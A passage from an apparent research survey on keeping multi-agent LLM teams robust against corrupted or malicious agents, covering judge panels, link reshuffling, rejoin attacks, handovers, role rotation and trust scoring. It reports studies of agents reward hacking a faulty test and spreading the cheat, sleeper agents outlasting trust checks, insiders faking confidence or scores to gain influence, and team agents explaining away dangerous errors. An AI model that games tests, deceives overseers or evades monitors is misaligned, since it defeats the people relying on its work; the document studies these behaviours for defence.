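independent judges would. However many judges a team adds, this number can't exceed 1/γ. Across the 13 models, the average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.49 on two of the test sets and 0.71 on the third. From these figures, the researchers conclude that even a very large panel is worth only about two independent judges on the first two sets and 1.4 on the third.

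These correlations probably overstate how much judges share errors, because two excellent judges would give similar scores just by recognizing good answers. A second measurement tracks shared errors more closely by recording how often judges are near the reference score, or far from it, on the same answers. On two of the test sets, that correlation was between 0.45 and 0.53, which makes three judges equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Some of this correlation may also come from answers that are hard for anyone to score, or from wrong reference scores.

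Judges from different developers aren't necessarily independent. On one test set, the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Mistral's Magistral Small had a correlation of 0.70, about the same as those of two Mistral models (0.69). The scores of two of Nvidia's Nemotron models had a correlation of only 0.30. A team that wants varied judges therefore has to measure how often they fail together instead of relying on who made them. Acharya and colleagues used a different model for each judge, so their figures don't show how strongly copies of one model are correlated. Copies probably agree more, but neither RoPoLL nor SolidWall measured this.

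When judges run on several models, the team can improve the draw by reserving a seat for each model. Suppose nine agents can judge, three on each of three models, and an attack fools every agent on one model. In a uniform draw of three judges, fooled agents get a majority 19 times out of 84, or 23% of the time. If the team instead draws one judge from each model, at most one can be fooled and the attack always fails. This makes the draw slightly more predictable, so an outside attacker who corrupts two agents on different models would control the panel 11% of the time, compared with 8% under the uniform draw. For most teams the reserved seats are probably still better, as long as the models don't share the weakness the attacker found.

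## Reshuffling who talks to whom

Besides drawing committees by lot, a group can change who hears from whom during the work, so that no agent keeps a well-connected position for long. This should help against an outside attacker whose map of the network is out of date. But in the largest comparison so far, which included no attackers, random reshuffling did not make debates more accurate. It also puts a bad agent in contact with many more agents than a fixed network would.

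### How PEAR moves agents between places

PEAR keeps a sparse graph of roles and changes which agent fills each role. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, five agents debated for five rounds, and each agent received critiques from two others per round. The method works like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone and rates its confidence from 1 to 5.
2. A program called the router lists many possible assignments of agents to roles and gives each one a score.
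3. The router draws one assignment at random, with better chances for higher scores.
4. Agents criticize each other's answers along the links of that assignment. Each agent accepts or rejects the critiques it receives and revises its answer.
5. The router updates each agent's influence score, which is half its old score plus half the share of its critiques that others just accepted.
6. The group repeats steps 2 to 5 in every round and settles the answer by majority vote after the last one.

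The score of an assignment is

S = 0.4T − 0.7I − 0.7L.

T is the share of links that run from a confident agent (4 or 5) to a less confident one (3 or below) with a different answer. I is the average influence score of the senders, with each sender counted once per outgoing link. L penalizes links from agents that rated their confidence at 1 or 2. The router therefore favors links from confident dissenters but limits links from agents that have already persuaded many others.

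By this formula, the influence penalty matters only if some roles write to more agents than others. If every role wrote to exactly two agents, the value of I would be the same for every assignment. The paper's worked example doesn't show which kind of graph the router used. Agent 3 wrote to all four others in the first round, but every agent wrote to exactly two in the second. Reassigning roles in one fixed graph could not produce both patterns.

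### Random links without an attacker

Feng and colleagues compared PEAR with four fixed networks and with a random one, in which each agent received critiques from other agents drawn at random each round. They used six language models and four sets of questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the six models.

| Network | Professional knowledge | Common misconceptions | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | All |
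|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 65.4 | 82.7 | 90.0 | 38.1 | 69.0 |
| Random every round | 64.0 | 81.6 | 90.7 | 39.8 | 69.0 |
| Chain | 63.0 | 79.0 | 90.4 | 40.0 | 68.1 |
| Ring | 62.0 | 80.0 | 89.8 | 39.7 | 67.9 |
| Star | 63.1 | 78.2 | 90.3 | 38.2 | 67.4 |
| PEAR | 70.8 | 87.6 | 94.7 | 46.0 | 74.8 |

These averages come from the paper's detailed results. Its text gives lower ones that don't match them.

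Random reshuffling did about as well as full connection and at most 1.6 points better than the other fixed networks. PEAR, which chooses links according to the agents' answers and confidence, did almost six points better than random reshuffling with the same number of links and about the same amount of text. Most of PEAR's gain therefore seems to come from how it chooses links, since changing them at random achieved little.

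One of the paper's theorems helps explain why random placement alone has so little effect. If the agents are interchangeable and the group uses a star with agent 1 at the hub, picking the hub at random before the start leaves expected accuracy the same, because every agent is as likely to be right as agent 1. The theorem doesn't apply when an attacker has corrupted agent 1 because it is the hub, since the agents are then no longer interchangeable. A benefit from random placement would therefore show up in a test with such an attacker, not in average accuracy on ordinary questions.

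Random links mixed opinions a little more than the fixed networks did. About 50% of them connected agents with different answers, compared with 43% to 45% in the fixed networks and 68% under PEAR. On a measure of how evenly influence was spread, where 1 means perfectly even, random links scored 0.97 and the star 0.96. The star's high score is weak evidence that its hub had little special influence, because the measure misses much of what makes a hub powerful. It uses the share of an agent's critiques that others accept, not the number, so a hub that persuades all four of its colleagues gets the same score as an outer agent that persuades its only colleague, the hub.

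None of the agents in these experiments was malicious. An insider could probably exploit PEAR, since agents rate their own confidence. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings can be inaccurate and suggest adding an outside estimate, but they didn't test agents that lie about their confidence. In the worked example, agent 3 was the only one with a confidence of 4, and it was linked to every other agent. Its answer happened to be right, and all five agents agreed on it after one round. The router would have favored a lying agent just as much if it had reported the same confidence in a different answer.

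The influence penalty would be slow to take effect against such a liar. With ten links, each link from a confident dissenter to an unsure agent adds 0.04 to the score, and the penalty subtracts 0.07 times the sender's influence. An agent whose critiques everyone accepts has an influence score of 0.5 after one round and 0.75 after two, so the penalty first exceeds the reward in the third round. By then the liar may already have persuaded a majority. An insider could also accept every critique from an honest rival, raising the rival's influence score so that it loses links later.

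### Changing networks under attack

*TopoDIM* (2026) presents a method that designs a new communication network for each question. In a small test, five agents worked on 360 programming problems, and the researchers instructed one randomly chosen agent to produce failing answers. The share of problems solved fell by 0.3 percentage points with TopoDIM, by an average of 0.43 points with three other methods that adjust the network, and by 1.2 points in a debate with fixed links.

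The results favor networks that change, but the differences are tiny. A loss of 1.2 points is about four problems out of 360, and 0.3 points is about one. The methods also differed in more than their links. TopoDIM lets agents exchange feedback and hold short debates, and it leaves out agents predicted to contribute little. It chooses the network from the question and the agents' roles before any agent has answered, so it can't react to what the bad agent writes. It may be robust simply because it has fewer links along which a bad answer can travel.

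In a separate test without an attack, the researchers replaced TopoDIM's chosen links with random ones. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points on the programming problems, 3.8 on general knowledge and 4.6 on competition mathematics. They didn't test the random network with the bad agent, so we don't know how well it protects against one.

Stronger results come from federated learning, in which computers train a shared model without pooling their data. In the decentralized form, each computer trains its own copy, exchanges it with its neighbors and combines what it receives. *Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data*, by a separate research group (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024), tested a moving target defense on a network of ten such computers, up to seven of them malicious. Each honest computer compared its neighbors' models with its own and tested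 them on its own data. It then dropped neighbors whose models looked suspicious and connected to others that looked better.

When seven of the ten computers in a fully connected network trained on false labels, the usual fixed defenses scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With changing neighbors, the scores were above 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three sets of images. Part of the gain was unrelated to the attacks. On the hardest set, computers with fixed neighbors scored only about 0.55 even without an attack, and the researchers attribute some of the improvement to computers connecting with others whose models resembled their own.

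The computers chose their neighbors by reputation and used chance only to pick a rule for combining the models. Changing that rule without changing the neighbors did no better than the fixed defenses. The method was also much weaker against backdoors, which make a model fail only when it sees a particular mark. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary data, so its reputation score was similar to an honest model's. The shop team faces the same difficulty with a worker that writes good code and hides one back door in it.

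Unpredictable links have a clearer purpose when the attacker blocks messages instead of sending false ones. *Arbitrarily Fast Switched Distributed Stabilization of Partially Unknown Interconnected Multiagent Systems* (Rezaei, Jafarian and Sicker, 2021) presents such a defense for the controllers of a physical system, which switch quickly among several prepared networks. The networks have no links in common, so an attacker who blocks one link can disrupt only one network. The design also leaves out links that attackers recently compromised. The researchers prove that the system stays stable no matter how fast the controllers switch, but the controllers' messages follow a known formula, and the proof doesn't cover controllers that send false messages.

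These experiments leave the main question open for language models. A direct test would give every group the same number of links and the same attacker, and compare fixed links, random links and links chosen by behavior. It would also need to vary whether the attacker corrupts a random agent or the hub, because random placement should help mainly when the attacker corrupts the hub.

### How many agents one bad agent meets

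An insider benefits from reshuffling because it gets new neighbors without any effort. Suppose a group has n agents, each with d neighbors, and redraws all the links at random every round. After T rounds, the expected number of different agents that one bad agent has met is

(n − 1) · [1 − (1 − d/(n − 1))ᵀ].

With 256 agents, four neighbors each and 20 rounds, a bad agent meets about 69 different agents if neighbors are reshuffled every round, compared with four in a fixed network. It has 80 meetings in both cases.

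Whether this is worse depends on how many times the bad agent must meet a colleague to do harm. If one meeting is enough, reshuffling exposes 69 agents instead of four. If it takes at least three, perhaps to build up trust, reshuffling almost solves the problem. On average, fewer than one agent would meet the bad agent that often in 20 rounds, while each of its four neighbors in a fixed network would meet it 20 times.

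The gap changes again if agents pass the harm on. The table shows how many of the 256 agents would be bad if every contact with a bad agent turned the other agent bad.

| Rounds | Fixed grid | Fixed random network | New random links every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | at most 17 | about 24 |
| 3 | 25 | at most 53 | about 100 |
| 4 | 41 | at most 161 | about 235 |

In a grid, many bad agents soon have mostly bad neighbors, so the harm spreads only at the edge of the affected area. Random links carry the harm to distant parts of the group, even if the links never change. Redrawing the links speeds up the spread further, because a newly corrupted agent doesn't waste its next contacts on the agent that corrupted it. Fixed, local links are therefore better for containing an insider, but they are also the easiest for an outsider to map.

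A compromise is to reshuffle agents only within small cells. If the 256 agents worked in 16 cells of 16, a bad agent would meet nearly all of its 15 cellmates over 20 rounds but no agents outside the cell. An outsider trying to find the agent in a particular position would still have to guess among the cell's 16 agents. This containment fails if the cells share a channel through which the harm can spread.

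### When one contact is enough

Real agents don't copy everything they see, but bad behavior can spread after very little contact. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit a correct program that failed the test, while a cheating agent could write code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

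For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could read its six neighbors' code from the previous round. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted correct code, and the other 191 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When the honest planted agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

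Copying probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Some agents cheated before any neighbor had, and in another experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test raised cheating from 0% to 14%. Smaller experiments give better evidence of cause, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw. Seeing one cheat that the records marked as accepted raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. Two more accepted cheats added only a few points, so a single contact caused most of the increase in these models. Reshuffling does the most harm under that condition. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

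Half of the large networks had clustered links, so that an agent's neighbors were usually neighbors of each other, and half had random links. Cheating reached 34% in the random networks and 26% in the clustered ones. This fits the idea that distant links spread bad behavior, but the experiment was too small to detect such a difference reliably. Vaid also shuffled the links only once, before the work began. If the planted cheater had been given six new random neighbors every round, it would have shown its code to about 23 different agents over four rounds, instead of the same six agents each time.

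Reshuffling would spread warnings too. When the honest planted agents warned others about the faulty test, cheating was at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Warnings worked much better before the system accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had marked as accepted, while 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. A group that reshuffles its links therefore has good reason to check work before marking it as accepted, since new neighbors may see the mark before any warning.

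Clearing an agent's memory can also stop it from carrying a bad habit to its next neighbors. Of the agents that had seen a cheat marked as accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the usual rate. In the large networks, where no cheat was marked as accepted, no agent cheated on a second problem.

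Fixed links and small cells don't help if every agent reads the same records. Vaid points out that a shared code repository or memory can spread one violation to the whole group. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case where agents seem to have picked up cheating methods from a message board. It isn't clear how much the board contributed, because agents were unlikely to find it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

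Giving each agent more neighbors can also weaken a bad agent's influence. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulations in which one agent tried to persuade networks of 18 to 42 agents on public policy. Direct contact with a persuader predicted a change of opinion in the next round, and posts that other agents passed on had a smaller effect. In four fairly sparse networks, 69% to 83% of agents moved toward a lone persuader, depending on the model. In the one dense network, only 22% to 52% did, perhaps because each agent had more other posts to read. Agents could follow or unfollow each other, but the researchers didn't reshuffle the links, and a single dense network is weak evidence. Still, the result suggests that a group that reshuffles should give each agent several neighbors at once, so that a bad neighbor rarely has the agent's full attention.

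### Finding random neighbors among liars

A program that knows all ten members of the shop team can easily draw new neighbors for them. In an open network of many thousands of computers that come and go, there may be no complete list of members. Members then learn about each other through gossip, sending their own names to the members they know and asking for more names. Attackers can exploit this by sending their names repeatedly until those names fill everyone's lists.

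Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues (2009), in *Brahms*, developed a way to draw a fair sample from such a biased stream of names. Each member does the following:

1. It secretly picks a random hash function, which turns any name into a random-looking number.
2. It applies the function to every name it hears.
3. It keeps the name with the smallest number so far and forgets the rest.

Repetition doesn't help the attacker, because a name produces the same number however often it arrives. Suppose a member hears seven honest names once each and three bad names 100 times each. If it picked an entry from this stream at random, it would get a bad name 98% of the time. The hash function lowers this to 30%, which is the bad members' true share.

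The sample is fair only if a member receives the names of honest members. An attacker might try to surround it so that it receives only the names of malicious ones. Brahms makes this harder through the way members gossip. A member doesn't update its contacts in a round when it receives suspiciously many unrequested names, and it regularly takes some contacts from its earlier samples, which are harder to bias. Bortnikov and colleagues show that the method can withstand attacks by a fixed share of all members, even though each member remembers only a small part of the network.

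The sampler ignores repeated names but counts new ones, so an attacker who can register a thousand agents still gets a thousand chances to be picked. Its choice also stops changing once the member has heard every name, because no later name can have a smaller hash value. A group that wants new neighbors every round would have to restart the sampler with a new hash function each time and wait for enough names to arrive.

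### Agents that leave and come back

Random placement has another weakness if agents can choose when to join. Even if every draw is fair, an attacker can have its agents leave and rejoin until they land in the group it wants. Suppose 100 agents work in ten groups of about ten, and each newcomer goes to a random group. One group has nine honest members and one controlled by the attacker. To control more than a third of that group, the attacker needs to move in four more agents from other groups, which would give it five out of 14. Each attempt succeeds one time in ten, so the attacker needs about 40 attempts on average.

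The cuckoo rule, by the computer scientists Baruch Awerbuch and Christian Scheideler, counters this by moving some existing agents whenever a new one joins. Every agent has a position on a line from 0 to 1, and neighboring agents form groups. A newcomer gets a random position, and all agents in a small region around it move to new random positions. An attacker that gets one more agent into its target group therefore risks losing some of those it placed there earlier.

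A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. If each arrival displaces k agents on average, and a share a of the agents outside the target group is bad, the bad share inside it levels off at about

(1 + ka) / (1 + k).

Without displacement, k is 0 and the formula gives 100%, so the attacker can eventually fill the group with bad agents. If each arrival displaces four agents and 10% of agents elsewhere are bad, the bad agents' share of the group levels off at 28%.

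That average is below a third, but a small group will often exceed a third by chance. If each of 13 members had a 28% chance of being bad, five or more would be bad 29% of the time. *Commensal Cuckoo*, which proposes an improved version of the rule, finds that the original fails largely for this reason. Even without an attack, random placement doesn't spread bad agents evenly. Suppose 100 agents, ten of them bad, are split at random into 25 groups of four, and each group can tolerate one bad member. On average, about 1.2 groups will have more than one. Larger groups reduce this risk, as larger committees do.

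The rule also needs positions that nobody can predict or bias. An attacker that could influence the draw would place its agents together. In *Robust Random Number Generation for Peer-to-Peer Systems*, Awerbuch and Scheideler call a robust source of random numbers crucial for stopping attackers that leave and rejoin, and design one that works even when everyone can read all the messages.

A team with a fixed list of members can defend itself more simply by sending crashed or restarted agents back to their old places. The cuckoo rule is more useful when outside companies or users can add agents at any time. It also exposes fewer agents to an insider than redrawing every link each round, because only the agents near a newcomer move.

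## What moving roles costs in coordination

Every reassignment also disrupts honest agents. Other agents can't plan with a leader they don't know yet. The new leader has to learn what the old one knew and may be worse at the job. It also becomes harder to hold anyone responsible for the result. Researchers have directly measured the losses from handovers and from poorly matched agents, but the evidence on planning and responsibility comes mostly from systems that didn't rotate roles.

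### Plans that depend on the next leader

Ethereum users normally have to wait for a new block to learn whether it contains their transaction. Some services offer a preconfirmation, an earlier promise from the proposer of an upcoming block to include the transaction. This works only if users know who that proposer will be.

RANDAO already fixed the random seed for each epoch's proposers at least one epoch ahead. But the draw also depends on validators' stakes, so a penalty or deposit after that could occasionally change the result. *EIP-7917* (Oshitani and Drake, 2025) proposed that Ethereum calculate and store the schedule in advance, so that it always covers the current epoch and the next one. Each proposer's identity is then fixed and public between 6.4 and 12.6 minutes before its slot. The change also stops validators from altering the draw by adjusting their stakes after seeing the seed,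 although nobody had found a way to exploit this. It was part of the Fusaka upgrade, which was scheduled for December 3, 2025 (Ethereum Foundation, *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement*, 2025) and which the Foundation now lists as live and stable.

On the discussion page for *EIP-7917* (2025), one developer estimated that the schedule would change unexpectedly less than once a year, but the reply was that preconfirmation services, as then designed, couldn't accept even that risk. Another commenter raised the risk of flooding attacks on known proposers and asked whether a fixed schedule would rule out secret leader election. Supporters answered that attackers could already see the next epoch's schedule almost exactly, so fixing it would help them little. Oshitani and Drake add that existing designs for secret election also prepare an encrypted schedule in advance, which Ethereum could store in the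 same place. The exposure therefore existed before EIP-7917, but the proposal encourages other services to rely on a readable schedule, and they would have to change if Ethereum later hid it.

Stouka and McMenamin, in *Future-Proofing Preconfirmations*, explain how a hidden leader could still make promises. It could reveal itself early, which gives up the protection, or publish a zero-knowledge proof that it leads a certain slot and has put down a deposit, without showing who it is. A contract would hold the users' payments until after the slot, because paying the leader directly could expose it. Stouka and McMenamin expect proposers to charge more because this is more complicated.

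Before writing code around the agreed format for payment records, a worker in the shop team may want to know whether the next coordinator will keep it. A public schedule would let the worker ask, but it would also give attackers more time to prepare. The team could instead record the format as a decision that binds every coordinator until the group changes it. Keeping the next judge's identity secret disrupts coordination much less, since workers have little legitimate reason to negotiate with the judge before a review.

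### What a successor doesn't know

A new coordinator often starts from whatever its predecessor wrote down. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much such notes lose. Language models played 56 small text games whose hidden rules a good note could explain in 300 characters. Either a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and passed on notes of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less when they relied on notes. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had in round four.

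Liu then changed one thing at a time to find the cause. The table gives average scores out of 5 for the last four rounds of the ten games in which GPT-6.1 Sol lost most.

| Who plays, and what they know | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent, with its whole history | 4.24 |
| A new agent each round, with the full record | 4.29 |
| A new agent each round, with a note written from the full record | 3.47 |
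| A new agent each round, with a note written from the last note and one round | 1.65 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score as long as the new agent could read everything. Shortening the record to a note lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82. Some rules take several rounds to work out, and in the ordinary chain no writer saw the evidence from several rounds together. Asking for a structured list of confirmed and rejected ideas didn't help, but allowing notes of 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83. Scores barely fell in games that the single agent solved within two rounds.

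The games are artificial, so losses in real work may be larger or smaller. Still, the results suggest that the shop team should keep the full record and have each coordinator write its handover note from it. This creates a security risk, because an instruction planted in the record would reach every later coordinator who reads it. Vaid found that cheating carried over much less through notes than within one conversation. To limit this risk, the team might pass on test results, decisions and file changes but leave out text from outside sources.

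An agent that takes over a task needs more work to finish it when it has only the files and no record of what the previous agent did. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 programming tasks and had a successor finish the work. A successor running on the same model needed a median of 99 events (actions and their results) with only the files, about 54 with notes, and 41 with the full log. It solved 46% of the tasks with the files alone and 51% to 53% with more information. Taking over took the most effort just after the first agent had begun to repair a failed test, because the files didn't show what had failed or why the code had changed. A team can therefore save effort by changing coordinators between jobs rather than in the middle of a repair.

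Agents that take over a task make mistakes even when they have its complete history. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda et al., 2026) tested six models on 739 unfinished tasks that depended on earlier events. For example, if one agent had already changed the address on an order, its successor had to recognize this and not repeat the change. With the full history, models met 89% to 95% of the requirements on average, but they met every requirement in only 42% to 58% of tasks. In a payment system, a single missed requirement could mean charging a customer twice. With only the latest part of the history, models met every requirement in 28% to 45% of tasks, and with a structured summary of the same length, in 37% to 52%.

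A random draw may also pass work between models of unequal ability. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through programming tasks. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how much of the gap between the two models' solo results each combination closed, where 0% is the weaker model's result and 100% is the stronger model's.

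| Switch | Successor sees full history | Successor sees only the files |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger, Claude | 47% | 64% |
| Weaker to stronger, GPT | 36% | 84% |
| Stronger to weaker, Claude | 50% | 28% |
| Stronger to weaker, GPT | 79% | 53% |

The stronger models did better without their predecessor's history, perhaps because it led them to repeat the same mistakes, while the weaker models needed it. For the Claude pair, continuing from the weaker model's full history cost $1.61 per task and solved 69% of tasks. Discarding that work and restarting with the stronger model cost $0.90 per task, including the discarded work, and solved 79%. A team with unequal models should therefore decide what to hand over after the draw has determined which model is taking over.

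### How long a term should last

Short terms waste time on handovers, while long ones leave a corrupted agent in place for longer. The following model, which is only an illustration, shows how a team could balance the two. Suppose each term lasts D minutes and each handover takes up h minutes of work time. Attackers corrupt the agent in the role at an average rate of r times a minute, and each minute under a corrupted agent does as much harm as losing c minutes of work.

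The chance of a corruption during a term is about rD. On average it happens halfway through, so the agent then stays corrupted for D/2 minutes. The average loss per minute is therefore about

h/D + crD/2.

Longer terms reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

D = √(2h/(cr)).

If a handover takes two minutes of working time, attackers succeed once every 1,000 minutes, and a corrupted minute does as much harm as a lost one (c = 1), the best term is about 63 minutes and the team loses 6.3% of its working time. If a corrupted minute does ten times as much harm (c = 10), the best term is 20 minutes and the loss is equivalent to 20% of working time.

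Rough estimates are good enough, since a term twice or half as long as the best one raises the loss by only 25%. Better handover notes also improve security in this model. If they cut the time lost to each handover from two minutes to 30 seconds, the best term in the first example falls to about 32 minutes and the total loss halves.

The formula assumes that attacks arrive at a constant rate, harm builds up steadily, nobody notices a corruption before the term ends, and every successor starts clean. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. If half of all handovers pass the corruption on, for example through an instruction planted in the notes, a corruption lasts one and a half terms on average instead of half a term. In the first example, the best term then falls to about 37 minutes and the loss rises to 11%. If every handover passes the corruption on, changing agents achieves nothing.

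Shorter terms don't help either if a corrupted agent can do all its harm at once, as with a back door in the payment code. The number of corruptions stays the same, and the extra handovers only add overhead. But the formula ignores the minimum time an attack takes, so it undervalues terms short enough to end before an attack can finish.

### Roles that need particular abilities

Random assignment does little harm in a role that all the agents do equally well, but agents differ widely in how well they do some roles. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested all 27 ways of assigning three models to three roles: a planner that read the full requirements, an executor that wrote the code, and a verifier that accepted or rejected it. As verifier, GPT-5.4 Mini wrongly accepted 36% of the failing work it gave a verdict on, compared with 60% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 77% for Gemini 3 Flash.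 The choice of planner made no clear difference to the share of tasks solved.

The shop team could therefore draw its planner from all the models with little loss in performance. But if it drew its judge evenly from these three, it would let through about 58% of bad work, compared with 36% if it always used the best one. A committee with one judge from each model, deciding by majority, would do worse. If the judges erred independently, it would accept 62% of bad work, because two of the three judges are wrong about bad work more often than they are right. Requiring all three to approve would reduce this to 17%, but could also reject close to half of the good work.

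A compromise is to draw only from agents that have passed a test for the role. Suppose nine agents can judge, three running on each of these models, and an attacker has corrupted one before a secret draw. Assume that the corrupted agent always accepts a back door the attacker plants, and that the others miss it as often as their models missed failing work in TeamBench.

| How the team picks its judge | Chance that it accepts the back door |
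|---|---|
| Always the same agent, which the attacker has corrupted | 100% |
| Random draw from all nine agents | 62% |
| Random draw from the three best, one of which the attacker has corrupted | 57% |

The smaller pool does slightly better even though the attacker is three times as likely to control the judge. The figures depend on how well the models detect back doors, which TeamBench didn't measure. The smaller pool is also made up of copies of one model, which may fail together.

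Teams can also overestimate how much they gain from a carefully chosen arrangement. When Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with different random seeds, the ranking of the 27 combinations changed almost completely. A team that always uses the combination that did best in one test may be giving up unpredictability for an advantage that was mostly luck. It would do better to rule out models that are clearly unsuitable for a role and draw at random from the rest.

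Moving roles freely also requires every agent to be good enough for the hardest role. *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes a search system in which the top-level verifier ran on a 7-billion-parameter model and two other agents ran on 3-billion-parameter models. It performed almost as well as a system with the larger model in all three roles and cost 42% less to run. The team would lose that saving if any agent could be assigned the verifier's role. Leading may also require special training. In *How to Train a Leader* (2025), a team with a trained leader did better than one with an untrained leader in nearly all categories of questions.

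Another approach is to match agents to roles separately for each question, as in *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Every model first drafts a contribution for every role. All the models then score all the drafts, including their own, and each role goes to the model with the highest average score. The researchers tested this method on 448 graduate-level science questions in two kinds of debate, comparing it with three random assignments and with using one model for every role.

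| How models get their roles | First debate method | Second debate method |
|---|---|---|
| Three random assignments, average | 52.8% | 57.4% |
| Best single model in every role | 54.2% | 58.9% |
| Models chosen for each question | 59.2% | 66.3% |

Random assignment was six to nine points less accurate than matching, but less than two points below the best single model. Accuracy varied by up to 6.7 points between individual random assignments. The models tested were older ones, such as Claude 3.5. Some of the gain from matching may not reflect skill at a role, because the models drafted contributions to the actual question and the scores could favor a draft that already contained the right answer. An attacker inside the group could also exploit matching by writing an impressive draft and giving itself a high score to win a role.

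### Who is responsible

When roles move between agents, each agent can assume that a problem is another agent's responsibility. This happens even in teams with fixed roles. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that selects which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

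The teams' programs caught fewer cases, with a gap of 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A team's behavior was therefore hard to predict from the model's ability or its results on another task.

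Transcripts of the sepsis task showed diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, so they found fewer dangerous errors, and they more often explained away the ones they did find or left them to others. Mutual reviews and a group chat didn't reliably help. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. About three-quarters of the gain disappeared when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. A safety document written by the manager raised the share by 15 points, apparently by making each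 programmer more cautious. Using both the lead and the document raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable option. The lead alone gave uneven results on two of the models.

The safety leads kept their role for the whole project and no agent was malicious, so the study doesn't show how well a rotating lead would work. A team could rotate the role and always have exactly one lead. But each new lead might assume that the last one had tested everything, so the team should probably require a new test of the complete program at every handover. A safety document is easier to combine with rotation because it stays in place when agents move. The lead's authority also creates a new central position, since a corrupted safety lead in the shop team could edit any part of the payment code. A separate judge should therefore still approve the lead's changes.

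### Records that follow the agent

Some defenses depend on knowing how each agent behaved in the past. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score that starts at 0.5 and changes after each question:

new score = old score · (1 + η · C · R).

Here C measures how much the agent contributed to the group's answer, R is a reward between −1 and 1 for the quality of that answer, and η sets how fast scores change. For example, if η is 0.2 and an agent contributes half of a very bad answer, its score falls from 0.5 to 0.45. After ten such answers in a row, its score would be 0.17. When the group combines its members' answers, it gives more weight to those from agents with higher scores.

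Scoring agents can work while the network changes. In one test, five agents, three of them malicious, received six new random links for every question, but each agent kept its identity and score. With agents running Qwen2.5, a small model, the group answered 75.5% of school mathematics questions correctly, compared with 65% without scores. However, a simple majority vote did even better on this test, and the method depends heavily on the separate model that judges the answers. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a weaker judge cut accuracy by 54%. The judge is thus a fixed central position that an attacker could use to ruin honest agents' scores.

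A history is even more important against sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular trigger appears. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, calculate an agent's trust as

a/(a + b),

where a counts its safe actions and b its unsafe ones, with extra weight on the unsafe ones. Suppose an agent has 19 safe actions, b is 1, and each further unsafe action counts ten times. Its trust is 0.95. One unsafe action lowers it to 0.63, and the agent would need another 190 safe actions to get back to 0.95.

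When an instruction from one agent to another looks suspicious, DynaTrust forms a jury of agents, chosen for high trust and relevant expertise rather than at random. It weights each vote by the juror's trust and stated confidence. If an agent's trust falls below 0.3, the system isolates it and gives its role to a replica with a clean memory.

In tests with five models and four agent frameworks, DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of attacks on average. The groups completed 84.9% of harmless tasks, almost as many as without a defense. Isolating agents after a single failed check blocked 94.8% of attacks but reduced the task completion rate to 66.5%. Removing the trust history from DynaTrust lowered the share of blocked attacks by about 5 to 21 percentage points.

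Building a history of an agent's behavior takes time. In a longer trial, a sleeper agent mixed attacks with normal work, and its trust didn't fall below 0.3 until the 69th turn. If the group had given it a new identity every 20 turns, its trust might never have fallen that low. Sleepers can also behave well until they qualify for juries, and Li, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that malicious jurors could coordinate to protect each other.

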